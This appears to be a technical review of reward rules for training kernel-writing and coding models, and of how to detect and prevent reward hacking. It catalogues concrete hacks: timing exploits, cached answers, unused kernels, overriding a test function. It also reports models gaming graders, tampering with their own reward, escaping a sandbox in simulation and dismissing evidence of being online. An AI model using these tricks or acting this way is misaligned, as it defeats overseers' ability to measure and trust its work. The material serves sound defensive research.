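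Once the speed-up exceeds the ceiling of 3, the model can earn a higher reward by slowing down its own kernel. Suppose the original program takes 100 milliseconds and the new one takes 10, half of it in the model's kernel. The reward is 1 + 3 + 0.5 = 4.5. If the model slows its kernel from 5 milliseconds to 28, the whole program takes 33, the speed-up still counts as 3, and coverage rises to 0.85. The reward is now 4.85, although the program takes over three times as long. Speed-ups above 3 were uncommon in these experiments, so the flaw may never have affected the results, but it could matter for a stronger model. Raising the ceiling beyond the speed-ups a model can achieve would avoid the problem. Applying the coverage term only below the ceiling wouldn't be enough, because a program just below the ceiling would then earn more than a much faster one.

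Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CompoundingKernel*, put no limit on the speed-up for most of their run. They tested each kernel on several input sizes and used the geometric mean of its speed-ups, so doubling the speed on one size counts the same whether the kernel was slow or fast there before. They rejected the score of their benchmark, SOL-ExecBench, which compares a kernel with the fastest time the hardware could allow:

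score = (t_b − t_min) ÷ ((t − t_min) + (t_b − t_min))

where t is the kernel's time, t_b the baseline's time and t_min the hardware limit. With t_b at 100 microseconds and t_min at 10, a speed-up of 2 scores 0.69, a speed-up of 5 scores 0.90 and a speed-up of 10 scores 1. The first doubling adds 0.19, but the doubling from 5 to 10 adds only 0.10. Qu and colleagues wanted agents to keep caring about those late gains. Late in the run they nevertheless ranked candidates by a version of the bounded score, and they don't report a comparison of the two.

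An uncapped score is less dangerous for this team than for the others because it didn't train a model. A fixed model, Claude Opus 5.5, wrote the kernels, and a controller running the same model chose which earlier kernel to build on. A false record in the archive misleads the search until a check removes it, whereas in training, the false record would already have changed the policy by the time a check found it.

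### What the comparisons found

Dai and colleagues compared their steps with a reward equal to the speed-up over compiled PyTorch for a correct output and −1 for a wrong one. The last column is a geometric mean over correct programs.

| Reward | Correct | Faster than ordinary PyTorch | Faster than compiled PyTorch | Speed-up over compiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 74.0% | 43.6% | 27.2% | 0.69 |
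| Speed-up | 96.8% | 90.4% | 60.4% | 1.25 |
| Steps | 98.8% | 98.4% | 96.8% | 2.11 |

Both rewards taught the model to write correct programs, but the stepped reward produced much faster ones, even though it gave nothing extra for speed-ups beyond 5%. One likely reason is that the speed-up reward gives as much for raising the speed-up from 10 to 11 on an easy task as for raising it from 0.5 to 1.5 on a hard one, while the stepped reward gives nothing more for the easy task. The techniques that beat a compiler, such as merging operations so that intermediate results never go back to memory, may also bring speed-ups far above 5% once the model has learned them.

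The experiment supports stepped rewards over rewards based on unlimited speed-up. It doesn't show that steps beat a capped or logarithmic speed-up, which would also have limited the effect of outliers. The two rules also used different references, since only the steps gave separate credit for beating ordinary PyTorch. And the agent had instructions to keep working until its code was at least 5% faster than the compiled program, which is exactly the result the steps rewarded.

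The AMDKernelVault researchers report how much each part of their reward mattered.

| Design choice | Sensitivity | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for compiling | High | Usable training signal rose from near zero to about 44% |
| No division by σ | Critical | Prevented training from collapsing |
| 0.2 or 0.4 for compiling | Low to medium | Both worked, and 0.4 gave more signal early on |
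| Cap on the speed bonus | Low | Steadied late training against false speed-ups above 15 |

These ratings are verbal, and the researchers report no scores for other caps. They attribute the low sensitivity to typical speed-ups staying well below the cap. If so, moving the cap would change few rewards. Yet four of the five kernels they present as examples have speed-ups above 4. The examples may be unusually good, but a designer whose model often reaches the cap shouldn't assume that its position is unimportant.

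The reward for compiling helped here, but when Baronio and colleagues used one to train the kernel-writing model Kevin, they got kernels that compiled and gave wrong answers. The difference may come from the starting success rate, which *AMDKernelVault* gives as typically about 6%. At that rate, 61% of groups of eight contain no success, and a reward for compiling gives the model something to learn from in many of them. Dropping the division by σ also kept that reward small when only one program in a group compiled.

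*Dr. Kernel* tests two explanations for a run that stopped improving. The share of programs faster than PyTorch kept rising, but the share at least 1.2 times as fast levelled off after about 100 steps. The researchers first suspected instability, because the software that generated the outputs and the software that trained on them computed slightly different probabilities. Discarding outputs where the two disagreed steadied the training but didn't raise the plateau. The researchers did raise it by adding coverage to the reward and filtering out programs with low coverage. The filter drops every program with coverage below 0.3 and keeps every program above 0.4. Because they added the reward term and the filter together, the published curves don't show how much the reward term alone would help.

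### Why the results don't rank the rules

The final speed-ups are not a fair way to choose between the reward rules, because the studies used different chips, programming languages and starting models. Their training algorithms also treat rewards differently. Dai and colleagues used PPO with a critic, *CUDA-L1* used GRPO with the division by σ, *AMDKernelVault* subtracted only the mean, and *Dr. Kernel* used leave-one-out, so the same formula could behave differently in each.

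The references differ too. Qu and colleagues found the same set of kernels to be 11.2 times as fast as compiled PyTorch on their own machines and 4.47 times as fast as the benchmark's baseline by the benchmark's timing. Of this 2.5-fold difference, a weaker reference accounts for a factor of about 2.1 and a faster clock for about 1.2.

The papers also calculate their averages differently. Dai and colleagues left incorrect programs out of their average speed-up and took the fastest program from each attempt, while *CUDA-L1* counts a failure as zero. Dai and colleagues also object that *CUDA-L1* trained and tested on the same 250 tasks. A lenient checker can raise any of these numbers. According to Qu and colleagues, a stricter re-test of KernelBench lowered the best model's speed-up from 1.43 to 0.88, so programs reported as faster than PyTorch were on average slower.

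### Which hacks can a rule stop?

Most hacks on this task make a program look faster than any legitimate one, so a cap can only limit how much reward they get. Changing the reward rule can stop a hack only when the hack scores low.

| Hack | What the program does | Could another rule stop it? | Check that catches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied reference | Runs the original PyTorch code, for a speed-up of about 1 | Yes, by paying nothing for code that isn't faster | Forbid PyTorch's own operators |
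| Unused kernel | Contains a kernel but never runs it | Only if the program is no faster | Record which kernels run |
| Extra queue | Does the work on a queue that the timer ignores | No | Wait for every queue before stopping the clock |
| Delayed work | Returns a placeholder and computes the answer after timing ends | No | Require a finished output in memory |
| Cached output | Returns an earlier answer | No | Verify the timed runs on new inputs |
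| Smaller problem | Reduces the batch size or dimensions | No | Let the evaluator set the sizes |
| Trivial optimisation | Speeds up a part that takes almost no time | Yes, with a higher bar or a reward for coverage | Measure where the time goes |

Copying the reference is an easy way to earn reward because a copy always passes the correctness test. Under the first version of the *Dr. Kernel* reward, a copy earns 2 out of 4. It would earn nothing if the reward required a speed-up of at least 1.05, but a model could still copy most of the code and speed up one small part. Dai and colleagues prevent this by forbidding the program to call PyTorch's ready-made functions.

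Whether calling a library is a hack depends on the true goal. Someone who just wants fast code may welcome it. In *CompoundingKernel*, a code review rejected a solution that relied on a library, although it had passed every automatic check. The kernel that replaced it ran at 0.30 times the speed of the baseline.

A kernel that is never called can fool a checker that looks only at the code's text. AutoTriton, an earlier system, gave no reward to code without the marker that declares a kernel in Triton, a Python-based language for GPU programs. The model learned to write kernels with the marker but sometimes didn't call them. Dr. Kernel reports that about 10% of the released model's programs on KernelBench's first level were hacks. In one of its examples, the program also skips the real computation when PyTorch is in training mode, which is the mode the evaluator used. Dr. Kernel's own checker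 records every kernel that runs and times the program in both training and evaluation modes. Without that check, training stopped improving after about 50 steps.

The extra-queue hack was widespread in *CUDA-L1*. A GPU can work through several queues at once, but KernelBench timed only the main one. In the first version of the system, 82 of 250 programs moved work to other queues, and the overall speed-up appeared to be 18-fold. Telling the model not to do this was not enough, so Li and colleagues changed the timer. Users on GitHub spotted the delayed-work hack, in which the program returns an object that computes its answer only when the correctness test reads it.

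A program that returns a cached answer should fail the correctness test, because an old answer is wrong for a new input. But the test allows small numerical differences, and a few old answers were close enough to pass. Li and colleagues tested each program on 1,000 random inputs after finding that the usual five were too few. Dai and colleagues kept to five but removed tasks whose answer barely changes with the input, since a stored answer would solve those. According to Qu and colleagues, observers traced a hundredfold speed-up claimed for the AI CUDA Engineer, an early kernel-writing system, to reused memory from the reference program.

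An extreme score is a reason to look closer, but it doesn't prove that a program cheats. The largest speed-up in *CompoundingKernel* was 1,062×, and the benchmark's operators timed that kernel and marked it correct. When a program's speed-up exceeds 3×, *CUDA-L1* times it again on a second GPU and accepts the result only if the two measurements differ by less than 10%. This catches random glitches but not cached answers, which are just as fast on the second GPU. To catch hacks, the system relies on a separate model that reads the code whenever the reward jumps, along with the three most similar cases from a database of known hacks.

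Some shortcuts are harder to classify. Certain kernels in *CompoundingKernel* timed several versions of themselves on first use and kept the fastest. Programmers often tune code this way, but Qu and colleagues decided it was a hack and banned it. Removing the timing step from one kernel cut its speed-up from 25.4 to 23.9, and the search soon made up the difference.

Another kernel scored 5.73 by using less precise arithmetic. It passed the official tests but failed on other input sizes. The corrected version scored only 4.17, but the search built on it and eventually reached 15.2. Accepting a lower score for sounder code did little harm in these two cases. In a third, the latest reported score after the correction was 0.48, down from 1.62.

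### The trivial improvement

*Dr. Kernel* calls its main problem lazy optimisation. Asked to speed up a sequence of operations, the model would write a kernel for a simple sum and leave everything else in PyTorch. In one such program, the new kernel took 0.014% of the GPU time. Even if that kernel took no time, the program would run only 0.014% faster. A better solution to the same task merged the operations, and its kernels accounted for 86.15% of the time.

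The first program's output is correct, its kernel runs, and its measured speed is real, so a check for cheating should not reject it. But the rule gives a large reward for correctness and only slightly more for speed. A program with a speed-up of 1 receives 2, and one with a speed-up of 1.2 receives 2.2. Adding the coverage term would increase the gap between the two programs from 0.2 to about 1.06.

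A stronger reference would also help. Measuring s against compiled PyTorch removes most of the reward for small changes, because they rarely beat it. AutoTriton shows the result of using a weak reference and ignoring speed. On KernelBench's second level, 30.6% of AutoTriton's programs were faster than ordinary PyTorch, but only 9.2% were at least 1.2 times as fast.

### Price four attempts

To compare the formulas, suppose a program takes 10 milliseconds in ordinary PyTorch and 8 when compiled. A model makes four attempts:

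- **Wrong:** The program compiles but gives the wrong output.
- **Trivial:** It takes 9.9 milliseconds, a speed-up of 1.01, and the new kernel covers 0.014% of the time.
- **Real:** It takes 4 milliseconds, a speed-up of 2.5, and the new kernels cover 86.15% of the time.
- **Cached:** It returns a stored answer in 0.1 milliseconds, a speed-up of 100. It passes the checks, and a small kernel that copies the answer takes up all of its time.

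For *CUDA-L1*, the table assumes that speed-ups average 1.5 with a standard deviation of 1, and shows the rewards before GRPO normalises them. The last column gives the chance of success above which an ambitious rewrite earns more on average than a trivial change that always works. The rewrite either achieves the real improvement or gives a wrong output.

| Rule | Wrong | Trivial | Real | Cached | Chance needed |
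|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA Agent | −1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 50% |
| CUDA-L1 | −1.5 | −0.49 | 1 | 1.5 | 40% |
| AMDKernelVault | 0.4 | 1.40 | 2.06 | 2.9 | 60% |
| Dr. Kernel, without coverage | 0 | 2.01 | 3.5 | 4 | 57% |
| Dr. Kernel, with coverage | 0 | 2.01 | 4.36 | 5 | 46% |
| CompoundingKernel, uncapped speed-up | 0 | 1.01 | 2.5 | 100 | 40% |

The uncapped speed-up is among the best rules for encouraging ambitious rewrites and by far the worst at limiting the effect of the hack. If a training algorithm subtracted the mean of these four rewards, the real improvement would get an advantage of −23.4, because the hack raises the mean to 25.9. Under the AMDKernelVault rule, the real improvement would get an advantage of +0.37. However, that rule rewards correctness so much, and speed-ups below 2 so little, that a model with an even chance of completing the rewrite would get a higher expected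 reward from the trivial change.

Coverage lowers the chance needed from 57% to 46%, which fits the finding that it reduced lazy optimisation. It doesn't prevent the code from returning a cached answer, because the tiny kernel that copies the answer has perfect coverage.

CUDA Agent's stepped reward is the only rule in the table that gives the cached answer no more than the real improvement. Even when the two rewards are equal, training can favour the approach that succeeds more often. If the model gets a stored answer past the checks nine times in ten but completes a real rewrite only half the time, caching earns an average reward of 2.6 and rewriting earns 1. Training then favours caching even though this rule has the tightest cap in the table, and only verifying the timed runs would prevent that.

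A designer can do more about the trivial change. If CUDA Agent's reward for a correct program that is no faster fell from 1 to 0, the chance of success needed would drop from 50% to 25%. But a weak model needs that reward to learn to write correct programs at all, so it would make sense to lower it only once most attempts are correct. None of the five teams reports trying this.

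## Test the rule for gaming before and during training

Several of the kernel-writing teams found hacks only after training had rewarded them. Smaller tests could have caught some of those hacks earlier. The smallest is to score a few outputs of known quality, and the next is a short run with a small model and a loophole left open on purpose. For the main run, the team then needs a measure of quality that never affects the reward, a full record of raw scores, and stopping conditions agreed on before seeing any results.

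### Price outputs of known quality

For each of about twenty tasks, the team should collect a good solution, a mediocre one and an example of every kind of cheat it can think of. The cheats should include an empty answer, a copy of the reference solution and a program that interferes with its own test. The team should run all the solutions and cheats through the scoring system that training will use, because a cheat may exploit the code around a test rather than the test itself. It can then work out the rewards and advantages in a spreadsheet, as described earlier.

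If the good and mediocre solutions earn nearly the same reward, the rule needs to change. If a cheat earns as much as the good solution, the checker needs repair, because a new rule would still use the same false score. Success rates also matter, as with the cached answers in the GPU example. If the policy solves a task honestly in 20% of attempts and a cheat passes the tests 95% of the time, a new check has to catch about 79% of those passing cheats before honest attempts earn as much on average.

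Every task also needs a solution that can pass, because a model can earn reward on an impossible task only by cheating. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) includes checking for one among its testing practices, because agents often look for workarounds when they can't complete a challenge.

### Train a small model with a planted loophole

An open-source environment for Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, is a good example of the second test. The model solves medium and hard LeetCode programming problems, and the prompt mentions that a function called run_tests() will check the answer. If the answer defines its own run_tests(), that version replaces the real one. The prompt doesn't mention this loophole. A response in the right format earns a reward of 0.5, and passing the tests earns another 3.

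Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of responses. The researchers trained it with GRPO for 200 steps, with 16 responses per problem. In every run, hacks outnumbered correct solutions after about 80 to 100 steps. On new problems, the trained models hacked 79% of the time, writing code that failed the real tests but passed their own. Another 14% of the time, they replaced the test function even though their solution was correct. The new problems used other names for the function, so the models hadn't just memorised one name.

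Models trained without the loophole had a hacking rate near zero, so the loophole caused the hacking. The reward depended on passing a fixed threshold, so a hack could never score higher than a correct solution. Hacking still became the main behaviour, probably because correct solutions were much harder to produce, as the starting model solved only about 20% of the training problems.

A designer can run an environment like this under each candidate rule and compare when hacks overtake honest solutions. The published runs took about three hours each on four of Nvidia's H200 chips, so repeats are affordable. Repeats are also necessary, because if a third of runs end in hacking, three runs in a row will still come out clean 30% of the time.

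Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) found in *SimHack* that the initial rate of hacking doesn't by itself determine when hacking takes over. The training step at which this happens varies substantially between training recipes and between repeated runs. Their simulator learns from a few smaller runs and predicts a distribution of likely onset steps for a new recipe. They used it to compare training curricula over the same set of scenarios, and found some that allowed training to run 96.6% longer without hacking.

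A planted loophole tests only for the kind of hack the designer thought of. A larger model may also find hacks that the small one never tries, so a test that finds no hacking is weaker evidence than one that finds some.

### Keep one measure out of the reward

Learning and hacking both raise the training reward, so you can't tell them apart from the reward alone. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) reports two reasoning tasks in which training accuracy rose sharply as the model exploited loopholes, while test accuracy stalled or fluctuated.

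*SpecBench* makes the same kind of comparison on 30 programming tasks, from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agent sees one set of tests, each of which checks a single feature from a written specification. A private set combines those features, as real use would. For a database, the visible tests check joining, grouping and filtering separately, and a private test may need all three in one query. The private tests add no requirements, so a complete program passes both sets. The paper's "reward hacking gap" is the visible pass rate minus the private one.

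| Program | Visible tests | Private tests | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler that looks up stored answers | 97% | 0% | 97 |
| Earlier compiler from the same search | 53% | 43% | 10 |
| SQL database with unconnected features | 100% | 35% | 65 |
| C compiler built under human supervision | 97.8% | 83.3% | 14.5 |

The first program doesn't compile anything and instead uses a 2,900-line table of outputs, which the agent made beforehand by running the visible test programs through a real compiler. The agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines earlier in the same search, but the search kept whichever version had the highest visible score. The agents in these experiments were already trained, so the experiments tested selection by score, not training. A training algorithm that compared the two programs by visible score would also have favoured the table.

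A gap can have causes other than cheating. In the database, the agent wrote each feature separately and didn't connect them, which is poor engineering. Such failures were common in *SpecBench*, while deliberate exploits were rare. The supervised compiler lost most of its marks by accepting invalid programs, which its development tests had never included. All of these gaps mean that the visible score overstates quality, but someone has to read the code to find out why.

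The appendix to *SpecBench* describes an earlier study by the same team that used two summary measures. The hacking rate is the share of optimisations that improve the public score without improving the private one. The hacking gap is the relative gain on the public score minus the relative gain on the private one. If a kernel runs 80% faster by itself but speeds up training of a whole model by only 5%, the gap is 0.75.

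The study used these two speeds as the public and private scores on 43 GPU tasks. GPT-5.1-Codex had a lower hacking rate than Claude Opus 4.5 (70.5% against 84.0%) but a larger average gap (0.96 against 0.70). A designer who tracked only one of these figures could pick the wrong model. The problem also grew with longer searches, as the share of tasks with a public gain exceeded the share with a private gain by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and 57.8 after 100.

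These rates probably include some real improvements, because a kernel counts as a hack whenever the whole model trains no faster. If the kernel accounts for 1% of training time, doubling its speed saves only 0.5%, which timing noise can easily hide.

A private measure also needs enough tasks to show a change. With 400 private tasks and accuracy near 50%, the standard error is 2.5 points, so a two-point move between checks is weak evidence of a real change. A team that uses the private result to choose between many rules or checkpoints needs a second private set for the final check, because the first set influenced the choice.

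### Look for the warning signs of each rule

Most signs of gaming don't show up in the average reward, so the training code should log the raw score of every output before applying any threshold, rank or cap. The figures below are invented and describe batches of 1,000 outputs.

With a **fixed bar**, the sign of gaming is results bunching just above it, as happens when salespeople pull orders forward to reach a bonus. Suppose the bar is a speed-up of 1.2. Early in training, 100 outputs pass, 40 of them below 1.25 and 60 above. Later, 500 pass, 420 below 1.25 and 80 above. Training should increase the number of passes, but the shift towards narrow passes is more suspicious. At the original proportions, 200 would be below 1.25 and 300 above. Every pass gets the same reward, so ordinary learning would not directly favour narrow ones.

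The innocent explanation is that the model has started to solve harder tasks on which only small speed-ups are possible. Designers can rule this out by comparing the proportions on tasks the model could already solve, and by timing the borderline programs again on new inputs. If most of those programs fall below 1.2, the model was exploiting the timer, its noise or the old inputs.

With **uncapped improvement**, the sign of gaming is a sudden leap in the highest scores. Suppose speed-ups have stayed around 1.1, and then 5% of outputs start to score 40. The mean jumps to about 3.0, while the median barely moves. A real discovery can look the same, as with the diagonal-matrix program in the GPU example. To tell them apart, a reviewer can read the first output that made the leap, run it on new inputs with a separate clock, and check whether it finishes faster than the hardware allows, which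 would mean it has not done the work.

With a **rank reward**, the sign of gaming is that the win rate rises while quality on private questions stays flat. The win rate has to be against fixed opponents, because the average win rate within a group is always one half. Suppose the policy's win rate against the starting model's answers rises from 50% to 80%, but its accuracy on 400 private questions stays at 62%. The judge may be rewarding a style rather than accuracy, or the answers may have become clearer, which the private questions don't measure.

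Blind comparisons by people can show which explanation is right. If people prefer the new answer in 104 of 200 pairs (52%, with a standard error of 3.5 points), that is far below the judge's 80%, so the judge is probably rewarding something people don't value. If people agree with the judge, the private measure is too narrow.

With a **cap**, the sign of possible gaming is many outputs tied at the maximum reward. Suppose the cap takes effect at a speed-up of 2, and the share of outputs that reach it rises from 3% to 70%. If the tasks have become easy for the model and the cap is now too low, the raw scores above the cap should be spread out, say from 2 to 3.5, and the easiest tasks should have reached the cap first. If 650 of 700 capped outputs have raw scores between 39 and 41, or the hardest tasks reached the cap as quickly as the easy ones, a shared trick is more likely.

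### Agree in advance when to stop

A hack can spread quickly once training starts to reward it. If hacks begin at one output in 1,000 and their odds double every ten steps, they make up 3% of outputs at step 50, 11% at step 70 and half at step 100. The average reward hardly changes over the first 50 steps, so someone has to read samples to catch the hack early. If 1% of outputs are hacks, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none, and a sample of 300 has a 5% chance.

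Reasonable conditions for a first run might be:

- Read any output that beats the best verified score by more than half before making the next update.
- Pause if the average reward has risen for 50 steps and the private measure hasn't risen by two standard errors.
- Return to the last clean checkpoint if more than 1% of sampled outputs are hacks.
- Remove any task whose only passes are hacks.

The run with the planted loophole can show whether these limits are too loose, since the designer knows when the hack took over.

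While Anthropic was training Claude Mythos Preview, the model started to write notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It also gamed a reward for honesty by adding too many caveats. In February 2026, Anthropic returned to an earlier checkpoint, discarding three days of training, and changed the environments before continuing.

The conditions should also specify who may overrule an alarm. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed environments as false positives, so those environments stayed in training too long.

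### What a learned hack can do to other behaviour

The reviewer notes suggest that training on one kind of task can change a model's behaviour on others. OpenAI calls a model reward-seeking if it forms beliefs about its grader and acts on what it thinks the grader rewards. Such a model may seek the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. According to OpenAI, training checkpoints of several leading models reason explicitly about what the grader will reward, without special prompting.

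An earlier Anthropic study examined, in a controlled setting, how specification gaming could develop into more concerning behaviour. In 2025, Anthropic researchers studied a large model that learned to hack its reward during the kind of reinforcement learning used for the company's products, and found that the hacking led to wider misalignment. Penalising hacks caught by a reliable monitor limited the spread, as did inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that hacking is acceptable.

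In August 2026, Anthropic reported a follow-up that used accidental flaws. It trained an Opus-class model on 80 real training environments where models had already hacked the reward or reviewers had found that they could. The resulting model strongly pursued high scores, even through potentially harmful actions. In simulated tests, where another language model simulated every tool, the trained model broke out of its sandbox and attacked Anthropic's and third parties' systems. It also tampered with its own reward function and gave advice on building biological weapons to satisfy a grader.

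The same model before this training and several publicly available Claude models all behaved less badly in the cybersecurity simulations. But this comparison doesn't separate the effect of hackable environments from the effect of more reinforcement learning. A control model trained on 80 sound environments would separate the two. The share of flawed environments was also far higher than in ordinary training.

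Anthropic ran the experiment partly to explain real incidents in which Claude models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It suspected that flawed environments had contributed, but its later assessment supports more caution about that explanation. In the most worrying incident, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly explained away evidence that it was on the real internet. The researchers found no single root cause in training for this reasoning, and it didn't become more common during reinforcement learning. Audits before release had also given no warning of misalignment this severe, so a team can't rely on a final test to find what it missed during training.

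### Choose between remedies

Changing the reward rule works when a hack does damage because of the size of its score. PAR, for example, kept several chat models from collapsing. Changing the rule helps much less when the hack and honest work get the same score, as in the Qwen3-4B environment.

**Repairing the environment and checker** removes the reward for the hack. Closing the loophole kept Qwen3-4B's hacking near zero. Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month in April 2026 and flagged over 10% of the environments for reward hacking, broken tasks or misconfiguration. It reinstated those only once they were fixed. It believes this work is a major reason why its released models are less likely to seek reward in dangerous ways, but it can't compare them with the same models trained without the repairs.

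Deng, Bie and Ponomareva are less hopeful, because environments become harder to secure as they grow more complex. Better tests can also have mixed effects. When the *SpecBench* researchers showed agents tests that combined features, the database's gap fell from 35 to 9 points, but the C compiler's gap grew by 25 points as the agent struggled to satisfy conflicting demands.

**Penalising detected hacks** requires a monitor. The Qwen3-4B researchers tried perfect labels, labels with deliberate errors, a probe that reads the model's internal activity, and a language-model judge as monitors. They either subtracted a penalty from the reward for flagged responses or excluded those responses from training. They ran each setup three times.

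| Intervention | Hacking after training |
|---|---|
| None | about 79% |
| Perfect monitor, penalty | about 0% |
| Perfect monitor, screening | 0.9% |
| 90% accurate monitor, penalty | 15% on average, with one run taken over |
| Probe, penalty | 0% |
| Probe, screening | one run taken over |
| Judge, penalty | mostly prevented |
| Judge, screening | two runs taken over |

With the perfect monitor, both methods also produced models that coded better than those trained without the loophole, and the researchers couldn't explain why. The judge was right only about half the time during training, though it caught roughly 85% to 95% of hacks, and its false alarms substantially reduced what the models learned. At equal accuracy, screening reduced coding skill slightly less than penalties did, but hacking became dominant more often. Each setup had only three runs, so small differences between rows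 are weak evidence.

One failure occurred because the penalty was 3, the same as the reward for passing. A hack earned 0.5 when caught and 3.5 otherwise, so with a monitor that caught 90% of hacks, it earned 0.8 on average. An honest wrong answer earned 0.5, so training still favoured the hack. If passing earns C and the monitor catches a share c of hacks, the penalty has to exceed C ÷ c, which is 3.33 here. A penalty of 4 would lower the hack's average to −0.1. But if the monitor also flags 10% of correct solutions, that penalty lowers the average reward for a correct solution by 0.4.

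Screening can fail because it shrinks the batch. If a monitor removes 200 of 256 responses and misses 20 hacks, those hacks make up 36% of the 56 remaining responses the model learns from. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva warn more generally that interventions during training can teach a model to hide its hacks instead of giving them up.

**Changing what the model is told** takes fewer resources. *Inoculation Prompting*, by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, introduced the method, which reduced hacking in a model trained on worked examples. In the Qwen3-4B environment, where the model learned by reinforcement, protection was partial and varied widely between runs, and the most protective prompt reduced coding skill the most. Anthropic's 2025 result was more favourable, but it concerned whether hacking spread to other misbehaviour, not whether the model still hacked without the instruction. A designer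 might therefore rely on something else to prevent hacking and use these prompts to limit the harm from hacks that still occur.

Other text can have unpredictable effects. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues found that documents that discuss hacking without demonstrating it could raise or lower the hacking rate. In the earlier study in the *SpecBench* appendix, agents were asked to review their own work for signs of hacking after each improvement in the public score. The rate fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on GPU tasks but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on ten algorithm problems.

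A newer approach restricts how training can change the model. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that parameter updates changed direction much more in runs with hacking than in clean ones. Restricting updates to the directions of a clean run delayed shortcuts on maths problems and better preserved performance, but the method requires having such a run first.

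A designer can also let the model report that a task is broken. To discourage false reports, the model states a probability p that a checker will uphold the report, and receives a reward of 1 − (p − o)², where o is 1 if the checker upholds it and 0 otherwise. If the true chance of being upheld is 30%, stating 0.3 earns 0.79 on average and stating 0.9 earns only 0.43, so an honest estimate earns the most. The designer would also have to request reports at random times, or the model could avoid a low score by never reporting. This idea would give a model an alternative to cheating on an impossible task, but it still needs testing.
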